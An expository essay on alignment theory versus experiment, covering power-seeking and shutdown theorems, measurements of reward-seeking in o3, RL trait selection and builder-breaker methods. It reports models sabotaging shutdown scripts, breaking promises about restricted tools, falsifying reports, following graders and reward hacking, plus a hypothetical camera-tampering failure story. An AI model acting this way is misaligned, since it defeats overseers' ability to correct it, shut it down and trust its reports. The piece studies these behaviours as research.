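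The largest gap is between the reward function and the goals an agent learns. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right end of a level, and the agent learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. Turner argued in 2022 that trained networks do not, in general, try to maximise reward. Reward determines how training adjusts the weights, and the resulting network may pursue something else or have no overall goal.

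Turner came to think that his first paper had made this mistake. He had also disagreed with another researcher who thought optimal policies had little to do with real agents, arguing that theorists should understand the ideal case first. He later wrote that he had been very wrong to disagree, and that ignoring the objection had made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan using internal goals, and that the 2022 paper has some chance of applying to real training.

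### Trained agents and philosophical objections

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to close part of the gap in 2023 with another theorem. They assumed that training gives an agent some goal consistent with the rewards it received, but does not determine how much the agent values states it has not yet seen. They proved that in a new situation where the agent can either shut down or continue to such states, it will probably continue. The proof treats the possible goals symmetrically, so it ignores any tendency of training to favour some goals over others.

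There is evidence of such tendencies in small agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents trained on more than 100 sequences of tasks and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features strongly influenced how the agents behaved. If this is also true of larger systems, a theorist would need to know which features stand out during training before estimating how likely an agent is to resist shutdown.

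Philosophers have questioned how much would follow even if the agents had random goals. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study such agents. He found some bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires or provide more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources or improving oneself. He concluded that these biases support predictions of catastrophe weakly at best. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argued that the theorems of Turner's and Krakovna's groups fall short of supporting the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence.

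The step from avoiding shutdown to taking power from people is particularly weak. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that the theorem would support a prediction of catastrophe if agents believed they had to disempower humanity completely to prevent shutdown. But an agent might have easier ways to stay on, such as being useful. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and said they did not yet understand when seeking power disempowers others.

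Other groups later ran experiments on language models. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that several models sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down mid-task. In some conditions a model did so in up to 97% of trials. Researchers at Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of this test and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. At least in that version, the models may have been trying to follow ambiguous instructions.

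Neither result tests the power-seeking theorems, which concern the proportion of reward functions that favour a behaviour. A language model comes from one training process, with rewards its developers chose. Theorists could have tested the original prediction on small agents at any time since 2019, by training several hundred on randomly rearranged rewards. If far fewer than two-thirds had moved right in the three-state example, they would have had a specific discrepancy to explain.

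### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Developers want to be able to turn an agent off with a button, and they do not want the agent to prevent them from pressing it or to press it itself. Thornley asked which preferences would keep an agent from doing either.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the conditions behind one of his results. The agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on what other options are available. It does not mind if probability shifts between outcomes to which it is indifferent. It plans by working backwards from the last decision, and it cares about tampering with the button only for its effect on what happens later. Under these conditions, the agent acts on its overall preferences between the lotteries its actions produce. It will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects when the button stays unpressed, and will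 try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects after a press.

For example, suppose an agent that values only coins expects to collect 10 if it stays on and 2 if someone presses the shutdown button. With an even chance of each, it expects 6 coins. If it can block the button for 1 coin, it will end up with 9, so it pays. If shutdown would bring it 12 coins instead of 2, it would rather press the button itself. Thornley also showed that more patient agents will give up more to influence the button. This is a problem because developers want agents that can carry out long plans.

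A developer could try to balance the rewards so that the agent is indifferent, but one extra coin on either side would give the agent a reason to interfere. The theorem does not rule out an agent that dislikes tampering as such, because that agent would violate the last condition. The developer would then have to ensure that the agent's idea of tampering covered every way of influencing the button.

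### Preferences only between trajectories of equal length

Thornley's solution drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. He proposed agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown, so pressing the shutdown button early makes it shorter.

This differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between 5 coins in a short trajectory and 8 in a long one would prefer the short trajectory if it offered 6 coins instead. Thornley's agent would still have no preference. But it would always prefer a short trajectory with 6 coins to a short one with 5, so it could still have a reason to work well.

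To see why it should leave the button alone, suppose again that blocking the button costs 1 coin:

| | Coins if the trajectory is short | Coins if the trajectory is long |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 2 | 10 |
| Pay to block it | 1 | 9 |

Blocking makes the long trajectory more likely, but it leaves the agent with one fewer coin at each length. An agent that compares only trajectories of the same length therefore has no reason to pay. In 2025 Thornley proved that such preferences, with some further conditions, lead an agent to maximise expected reward while ignoring how likely each length is. But such an agent might also neglect to protect itself from accidents that would end its work early.

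### The gridworld tests

The theorem does not show whether training can produce these preferences. Thornley and four colleagues tested this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), using gridworlds, small grids where an agent moves from square to square. The agents could collect coins and press a button that delayed shutdown.

Researchers cannot observe a missing preference directly, so the group chose two measures of behaviour. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length of its trajectory. Neutrality is the entropy of its choices between lengths. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.97 if it splits its choices 60/40, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

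They then designed a reward function to encourage both. It scores coins as a share of the maximum available for each trajectory length, so longer trajectories do not earn more because they contain more coins. Within a series of episodes, it also reduces the reward each time the agent repeats a length. The agent cannot remember earlier episodes, so it cannot alternate between lengths.

In a simplified version with two episodes, an agent that collects every available coin earns 1 in the first episode. In the second, it earns 0.9 if it chooses the same length again and 1 if it chooses the other length. The agent earns 1.9 in total if it always chooses the same length, 1.918 on average if it chooses one length 90% of the time, and 1.95 on average, the most it can get, if it chooses each length with equal probability.

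Agents trained this way learned to be both useful and neutral, while agents rewarded only for coins did not learn neutrality. The group later extended the method to larger neural-network agents and a fine-tuned language model. These remained useful and neutral in situations they had not seen in training, which a table of memorised moves could not do.

A neutral agent in these gridworlds still delays its shutdown about half the time. The experiments show that training can make an agent choose randomly between earlier and later shutdown, but the claim that such an agent will not give anything up to influence a shutdown button depends on the theory. Testing that claim would require offering trained agents ways to block the button that involve a sacrifice, including ways they had not seen before.

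### What the early tests changed

Because Thornley's group tested early, they had to turn an abstract property of preferences into something they could measure and reward. The 2024 paper provided a training method and two scores, so the next experiments could test whether the result held in larger systems. The power-seeking papers, by contrast, described a tendency across all reward functions and did not specify what an experimenter should observe in a particular agent. Researchers argued about their assumption gap for years, and Turner changed his mind because he came to understand reward better, though no measurement had contradicted him.

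This comparison makes Thornley's approach look somewhat better than it should. He wanted to design a new kind of agent, and training an agent to fit a chosen design is easier than predicting what other people's training will produce. His test results have also been favourable so far, so unlike the trials with human debaters, they have not yet forced a correction to the theory. The tests have mainly helped by showing early that the proposal could be implemented, at least on a small scale.

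### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Turner's objection suggests an experimental question about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to pursue reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, studied a version of this question in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a program or another model. In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, while stray text indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

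Such reasoning is an unreliable measure, since a model may act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. A model may also distrust claims that it reads in a prompt. The group therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training:

1. They wrote realistic articles and textbooks stating that graders reward one style of code while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite style.
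2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

The difference is the grader gap. For example, if the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. Opposed preferences help rule out other explanations. If the documents only made one style more familiar, or led the model to respond as if users wanted what graders wanted, we would not expect it to follow the grader consistently.

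The group applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to increase over the run. The gap stayed small when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

They also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish the task only by using it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports. The late version's honesty depended strongly on what it believed the grader rewarded, much more than the early version's did. A model like this might pass honesty tests only because it believes graders reward honesty.

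This measurement has better support than most because the group checked it on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three models to please the user, the grader or the developer, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right authority each time. They also measured two models that Redwood Research, a non-profit, had trained to exploit flaws in their grading. The average grader gap for one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b. It rose far less in the one based on Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's view that this model had learned the habit less thoroughly. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), suggests using the method for other tendencies that models might hide if they recognised a test.

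The result limits how far one can take Turner's argument. Reward need not become a model's goal, but in this run the model became more responsive to what it thought would earn reward. The evidence comes from one training run, and the definition does not distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose.

### A theory of what training selects

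In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research ask why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, separates the change in a trait into contributions from different training pressures and quantifies each one. The theory describes a process that experimenters can observe at every step, rather than the ideal agent of the earlier theorems.

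*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a related approach with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. For a fixed set of possible answers, let an answer's growth factor be its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with the growth factor

The covariance is positive if the probabilities of answers with the trait tend to grow by a larger factor than those of other answers. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and 60% of these are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. A training step makes every correct answer 5% more likely and every wrong one 5% less likely. The share of confident answers rises from 50% to 50.5%, even though the reward depends only on correctness.

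The paper tests this on a simple policy that stores a probability for every action. The reward depends only on an action's quality, and the experimenters vary how common the trait is and how strongly it correlates with quality. The trait becomes more common when the correlation is positive and less common when it is negative, as the equation predicts. But the equation is an identity when every term is known exactly, so close agreement here mainly confirms that the calculation is correct. Language models are a harder test because researchers must estimate the terms from samples. The paper applies the equation to small language models, and Apollo Research report that their own framework holds across several training pipelines and models.

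The framework's most important prediction for safety is that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training should favour strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. As a simplified example, suppose each skill that works in only one environment starts out 100 times as strong as reward-seeking, and each training step that rewards a strategy makes it 1.1 times as strong. If all 100 steps take place in one environment, they strengthen the skill and reward-seeking equally, so the skill remains 100 times as strong. If the steps are spread evenly over ten environments that each need a different skill, each skill is rewarded in only 10 steps and becomes 2.6 times as strong. Reward-seeking is rewarded in all 100 and becomes about 14,000 times as strong, which makes it about 50 times as strong as any one of the skills.

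This assumes that reward-seeking transfers perfectly between environments and that the skills do not transfer at all. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a toy model, similarly finds that enough additional variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out rarer. In that model, the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a power law. In real training, general skills such as arithmetic and careful planning also transfer, so variety might favour those instead.

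The o3 measurements are consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning can select for reward-seeking, but they do not test the prediction about task variety, because the group compared stages of a single training run. A direct test would train copies of one model with equal compute, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and then measure each copy's grader gap. Brown and Young's experiments show that researchers can compare this many training histories when the agents are small.

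Connecting the result to shutdown would take a separate experiment. A reward-seeking model might accept shutdown in every test because it believes graders reward compliance. Experimenters could use Højmark's method to give two copies of the model opposite beliefs about whether graders reward accepting shutdown, then see whether the copies behave differently.

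## When alignment theorists choose to prove and when to test

Alignment theorists have argued at length about whether to test a theory early, as Thornley's group did, or prove more theorems first, as Turner's did. Some want to get the theory right before relying on experiments, some test their ideas against imagined failures, and others want a measurement after every major result. They disagree mainly about how much anyone can learn from today's AI systems.

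### Prices for unproved statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) took a theory-first approach to how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. The paper came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first groups to study the dangers of advanced AI.

Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, so anyone certain of the first must be equally certain of the second, even without having calculated the digit.

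Garrabrant and colleagues treated probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 60% is a price of 60 cents. Each day the prices change and a slow process proves a few more theorems. Traders are polynomial-time algorithms that buy and sell at the current prices. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no such trader can earn unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

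Suppose a program can't output both 0 and 1, but the market prices each possibility at 60 cents. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. If the market made the same mistake about infinitely many programs, the trader's profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to avoid this mistake, even for programs that nobody has had time to run. Similarly, if the digits of π have no pattern that a fast algorithm can exploit, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" must settle near 10 cents.

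The group constructed an algorithm that satisfies this criterion. They also showed that the criterion implies many of the properties that philosophers and logicians had wanted from such a reasoner since 1950, such as being right about 30% of the time when it gives a probability of 30%. This tested the definition, since a criterion about trading profits might have implied none of these properties. But the test compared the definition with people's intuitions about good reasoning and did not involve any existing reasoner.

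The algorithm would take far too long to run, and most of its guarantees hold only in the limit of unlimited time. Nobody can calculate in general how long the prices take to settle, because that would let an algorithm separate all provable statements from all refutable ones, which logicians know to be impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

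### Kosoy's case for theory first

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is a broader attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the world, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, partly because some programs never finish and no algorithm can always tell which. AIXI also assumes that the world is simpler than the agent.

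Kosoy's main addition is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that have only partial descriptions of worlds too complicated for them to simulate. For example, if a world contains a machine that predicts the agent by simulating it, the agent can't also simulate the machine, because each simulation would have to contain the other. In 2025, *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* gave an upper bound on an agent's regret (the reward it loses compared with the best strategy) in such worlds. The algorithm in the proof forms its beliefs much as a logical inductor does, then acts on them. The 2016 theorem was therefore useful to later theorists, though no one has built a practical system from it.

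In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy explained why she puts theory first. One reason is that nobody can safely extend a trend without a theory of what causes it. Behaviour may change suddenly beyond the measured range, or developers may switch to different algorithms, and with dangerous systems they may notice too late. Another reason is that algorithms are mathematical objects, so theorists can study them with pen and paper, whereas physicists need data about nature.

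The first reason supports having a theory, but an untested theory, like a trend, can fail outside its regime of validity. Cagnetta and colleagues' account of scaling laws comes closer to what Kosoy wants because it predicts where the curve should bend, but they needed measurements of real text to make that prediction.

Kosoy acknowledges that the second reason is weaker for neural networks, whose behaviour depends on the data as well as the algorithm. Theorists have proved that no algorithm can feasibly learn some of the things a network could represent. Yet real networks keep learning useful things, so real data must have helpful properties that nobody has described mathematically. She thinks physics and other sciences may already contain enough information to work everything out. That may be true in principle, but physicists had the equations for quarks for decades before they could use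 them to calculate the muon's magnetism accurately.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but less sure that it would arrive in time. She reported good progress for the hours invested and no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole project. It is hard to know how reassuring this is, because experiments are one of the main ways to find such an obstacle.

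Readers do check the work for logical errors. One of Kosoy's conjectures concerned how far an agent's behaviour determines the utility function it maximises. A reader asked about changing the value of a bad position in Go from −1 to −1.01, which should not affect the winning strategy. Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false", since one can change the utility function's values after actions the agent never takes, and suggested several repairs. Another reader then gave a counterexample to one of them. Such corrections are quick and take little effort, but they can't show whether the definitions describe any system that developers might build.

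### Will evidence from weak systems carry over?

Nate Soares of MIRI gave a more radical reason to distrust experiments. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted a "sharp left turn", at which AI systems start to work very well in domains far from their training. He expected their alignment not to carry over to those domains. If he is right, researchers could learn little about the first dangerous model from tests showing that every current model behaves well.

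Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, developed this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish the period before AI systems could kill everyone from the period after. Many people reply that progress is gradual, so developers can keep learning as they go. According to a comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, this reply misses the point because developers can learn from failures in the first period but won't survive failures in the second, so what they learn in the first still has to carry over, however smoothly the systems improve.

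*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that the case is much weaker than this, because developers will train systems to follow instructions on many kinds of easily graded tasks, and the habit may carry over to harder tasks and more capable systems.

Experimenters can test part of this disagreement by aligning a weak model and seeing whether the same method works on a stronger one. A long run of successes would be evidence against Soares, who expects the method to stop working at some point. It would not settle the question, because people can recover from a failure in any safe experiment, and the crucial case is one where they cannot.

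The objection that experiments rely on extrapolation also applies to theory. Theorists base their assumptions about a superintelligent agent on what they know of people, animals and existing software. When they prove a theorem from those assumptions, they extend them to a system nobody has observed, much as an experimenter extends a trend. Every plan for aligning such a system depends on extrapolation, whether it uses proofs, measurements or both.

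One response is to make each extrapolation smaller. Developers could train only slightly stronger models each time, predict how each will behave, and make sure they understand it before training the next. A method with a 5% chance of failing at each of ten steps would still fail at least once about 40% of the time, but an early failure would probably be small enough to notice and repair. Companies competing to release stronger models have little reason to go this slowly.

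### Failure stories in place of experiments

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes a different way to deal with the lack of evidence. He wanted to prevent what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI system deliberately deceives people and resists correction. He hoped to do this without relying on how neural networks happen to generalise, so he alternated between proposing a training algorithm and inventing a plausible story in which it fails. A single story was enough to reject the algorithm. ARC calls this the builder-breaker method.

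His first example is a system that searches for plans whose predicted video footage looks good to human judges. The failure story goes as follows:

1. The system's model of the world is better than the judges' understanding.
2. Some plans gain influence in ways that the judges can't see.
3. The system can use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show a fiction.
4. The fiction looks better than any real outcome, so the search selects it.

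Christiano didn't know whether this would happen in practice, but it contradicted nothing he knew about the world, so he looked for another algorithm. He then considered giving the judges AI assistants, as in debate. That fails if the system learned its model of the world through a search too large to break into pieces that an assistant could explain.

The third example shows that a story can fail too. Christiano considered training a model that people could understand and use to make the same predictions as an AI system. He then imagined a system that predicts everything by simulating atoms and learns nothing about how atoms relate to the things people care about. This story was inconsistent because the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. He could repair the story by having the system use concepts that are simpler than atoms but still alien to people, so he went back to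 changing the algorithm.

Stories take the place of experiments here, and they are much faster but less conclusive. In a comment, Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a story is convincing enough to justify looking for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves otherwise. Yet at a workshop in about 2016, he had discussed a difficulty with iterated amplification, one of his own proposals, in translating between languages when the human helpers know only one of them. Until mid-2017 he still thought that something like the proposal might work without many big changes. A measurement can also be disputed, but it would have been harder to set aside for that long.

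Christiano compares his method to early cryptography, in which researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually turned those stories into exact definitions. He admits the comparison is imperfect. A computer scientist who suspects that an algorithm is slow on a particular network of points can write out the whole network and check, but nobody can write out the whole world in which a failure story takes place.

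Critics object that the method can steer researchers away from simple solutions. If a speculative danger is enough to rule out ordinary reinforcement learning, researchers may spend years on complicated alternatives without finding out whether the danger is real. One remedy is to let the builder answer with an experiment, which helps when the disputed behaviour already occurs in small networks.

If Christiano reached a precise algorithm and could find no failure story, he planned to implement it next. He expected experimenters to measure what the theory leaves open, such as whether a safe method needs 1.01 or 101 times as much computation as an unsafe one. He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method that looks as if it works. He also saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight would come and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical work to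 proceed at the same time.

### The historical case for testing often

Supporters of frequent testing often point to the history of technology. Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine in 1712 and James Watt greatly improved its efficiency in the 1760s, but Sadi Carnot did not publish a theory of the limits on such engines until 1824. Steelmakers also improved their processes long before anyone could explain them. Darwin's theory is a different kind of example, because it follows from a few facts that breeders had known since antiquity, such as that offspring resemble their parents, but nobody worked it out until the nineteenth century.

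Pure reasoning is also likely to go astray because valid steps can lead in many directions. If a theorist has ten valid moves at each of six stages, a million arguments are possible, and few of them may apply to the intended system. Without new evidence, a field may split into schools that refine their own positions for decades and never settle their differences.

These examples are selective, and others favor theory. Einstein developed general relativity with few new measurements to guide him, and von Neumann gave examples of abstract mathematics that physicists later needed. The steam engine also provides an argument for theory, since the theory came fifty years after a working machine. That delay did little harm, but a similar one could be disastrous with superintelligent AI. A supporter of testing can answer that researchers should produce the feared problems early, for example by training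 weak models to deceive people and then studying them.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues propose a science of neural networks that would test its theories continually. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that explain how things move. They want it to meet seven requirements:

1. Fundamental: it starts from the equations of training, and theorists eventually derive any temporary assumptions from them.
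2. Mathematical: it makes exact quantitative statements.
3. Predictive: simple, repeatable measurements confirm its claims.
4. Comprehensive: it covers the training process, the hidden representations and the final weights together.
5. Intuitive: it gives simple explanations.
6. Useful: developers can apply it, for example to choose training settings and to support safety work.
7. Humble: it comes with a clear account of where it stops working.

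A network with two weights shows what they have in mind. Its output is *w*₁*w*₂ times the input, and it trains on an input of 1 with a correct answer of 6. Endlessly many pairs of weights fit this example, including 2 and 3, or 1 and 6. If *g* is the rate at which the loss changes with the output, very small training steps move *w*₁ at a rate of −*gw*₂ and *w*₂ at a rate of −*gw*₁. The rate of change of *w*₁² − *w*₂² is then

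−2*gw*₁*w*₂ + 2*gw*₁*w*₂ = 0

so this difference never changes. If training starts at *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 1, the difference stays at 3, and the only positive weights that also multiply to 6 are about 2.77 and 2.16. Anyone can check this prediction by running the training.

Real training takes steps of a finite size *s*, and each step multiplies the difference by 1 − (*sg*)², so we can also predict how far training will depart from the theory. With a loss of half the squared error and a step size of 0.01, the difference shrinks by 0.16% at the first step and by less as the training error falls.

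Researchers first noticed such conserved quantities in linear networks and later traced them to symmetries, such as the output staying the same when *w*₁ is doubled and *w*₂ is halved. This let them find similar quantities in nonlinear networks that have their own symmetries, including the transformers used for language models.

Critics reply that we learn very little about frontier models from results like these. They think learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew, and that the main exception is the method for carrying training settings from small models to large ones. They say even that method can be found by experiment or with simple toy models. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of a whole language model will take a long time, but argue that theories of single parts can be useful sooner. They also argue that knowing the right basic objects helps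 people ask better practical questions, as knowing about atoms did for the rest of science.

The critics are right that learning mechanics has few applications so far, though the method for carrying settings over is a significant one. A more serious limit for alignment is that learning mechanics is meant to predict average behaviour accurately, without worst-case guarantees. A theory could predict a model's average loss to four digits and miss a catastrophe that occurs once in a billion requests. Learning mechanics is also not meant to identify what a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues compare it to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its goals and personality to psychology. Nobody has yet connected the three levels well enough to derive a model's honesty from its training equations.

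### Who proves, who measures and what counts as failure

These positions lead to different working arrangements.

| Programme | Who does the measuring | What would count against an idea |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | nobody yet; Kosoy hoped to start an experimental group | an error or obstacle in the mathematics |
| Christiano's method of 2021 | engineers, once an algorithm is precise | one plausible failure story |
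| ARC since 2025 | its own researchers and outside contestants | estimates less accurate than sampling |
| Learning mechanics | mostly the theorists themselves | a measurement that disagrees with the prediction |

Money and staff explain part of the difference. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for a grant to hire a third researcher for her group, which aims to prove that alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions, but the request raised nothing. She has also said that she has more open problems ready than researchers to work on them. A group that small would have to give up much of its mathematical work to run experiments.

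Organisations also pass problems to outside mathematicians, as UK AISI does through its Alignment Project, which publishes a research agenda by subject. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks how the training process shapes what a model does in new situations. It lists reasons a model that did well in training might still act unsafely, such as a change in the inputs, a badly specified reward or a failure of human oversight. The mathematician still has to choose the assumptions, and someone new to alignment may choose ones that lead to a good theorem but don't account for the unsafe behaviour.

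Contestants in ARC's contest needed no views on alignment, because the networks and the scoring rule were fixed. The organisers were responsible for making the task relevant to alignment, and they changed the networks after the first phase. Collaboration can also start informally, as when outsiders corrected the prover–estimator paper and joined its authors.

In an overview of its work, ARC acknowledges that its study of rare outputs had a disappointing result and says it has stopped pursuing most of the approaches in its first major report.

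It does not say what result would make ARC abandon the larger plan, and a reader criticised this part. ARC's diagram of its research placed one idea, heuristic explanations, beneath almost everything else, and the reader saw only loose associations to justify placing it there. ARC replied that it was comfortable defending a mathematical approach in general but was less sure of more specific versions, and that in hindsight it had focused too much on the most specific one.

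### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, the effort of proving theorems limited how many a research programme could produce, but AI is changing that. AI systems did most of the work on the 2026 proof of the binary perceptron's capacity, and similar help could greatly benefit a programme such as Kosoy's, which has more problems than people to work on them. A reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* complained that people who talk about automating alignment research seldom consider what the automated researchers should work on, and suggested Kosoy's problems. Another commenter thought that theories based on AIXI were overrated as a way to reduce AI risk.

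AI systems can also do the experimental work. Anthropic had AI agents work on ten alignment failures, such as deception. The agents improved scores on safety benchmarks without reducing the models' capabilities. Their best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

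This is good evidence that agents can search for solutions to a defined problem, but weaker evidence that they can choose problems, because people had already decided which failures mattered and how to score them. If a benchmark for deception measures the wrong thing, a better search will find ways to raise the score that may not reduce deception.

If AI makes theorems easier to prove, judging their relevance could become harder, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of the theorems whose assumptions fit real networks and 20% of those whose assumptions don't. Human theorists, who choose their problems carefully, send ten theorems, five of which fit. The reviewer accepts four that fit and one that doesn't, so 80% of the accepted theorems are relevant. An AI system then sends 1,000 theorems, 50 of which fit. The reviewer accepts 40 that fit and 190 that don't, so only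 17% of the accepted theorems are relevant.

Experiments can filter out many of the accepted theorems that don't fit. Suppose an experiment passes 95% of the theorems that fit and 10% of those that don't. Of the 230 accepted theorems, 38 that fit and 19 that don't would pass, raising the share that fit to two-thirds. The reviewer still helps by reducing the number of experiments from 1,000 to 230.

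So experimenters can partly replace scarce judgement about relevance with measurements, but only for theories of existing networks. For theories about systems that nobody has built, the reviewer's 17% is the final figure, and more valid proofs won't raise it.

Making proofs easier to produce could also make theories easier to test. An AI system could derive what an abstract theorem implies for a network small enough to train in an afternoon. Theorists often skip this step because it is tedious. The system could also look for contradictions among a theory's assumptions, or write failure stories in more detail than Christiano could. Whether this happens depends on what people ask for, since rewarding a system for the number of theorems it proves would not favor theorems that an experiment could refute.

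Simon and colleagues think human experts are more likely to make the important advances in the theory of AI together with AI systems, though some people conclude that humans should leave the theory to AI. They add that people who want to oversee AI need a theory they can understand, unless they trust AI systems to police themselves. Even if software checks the proofs, those people will still have to judge whether the assumptions fit.
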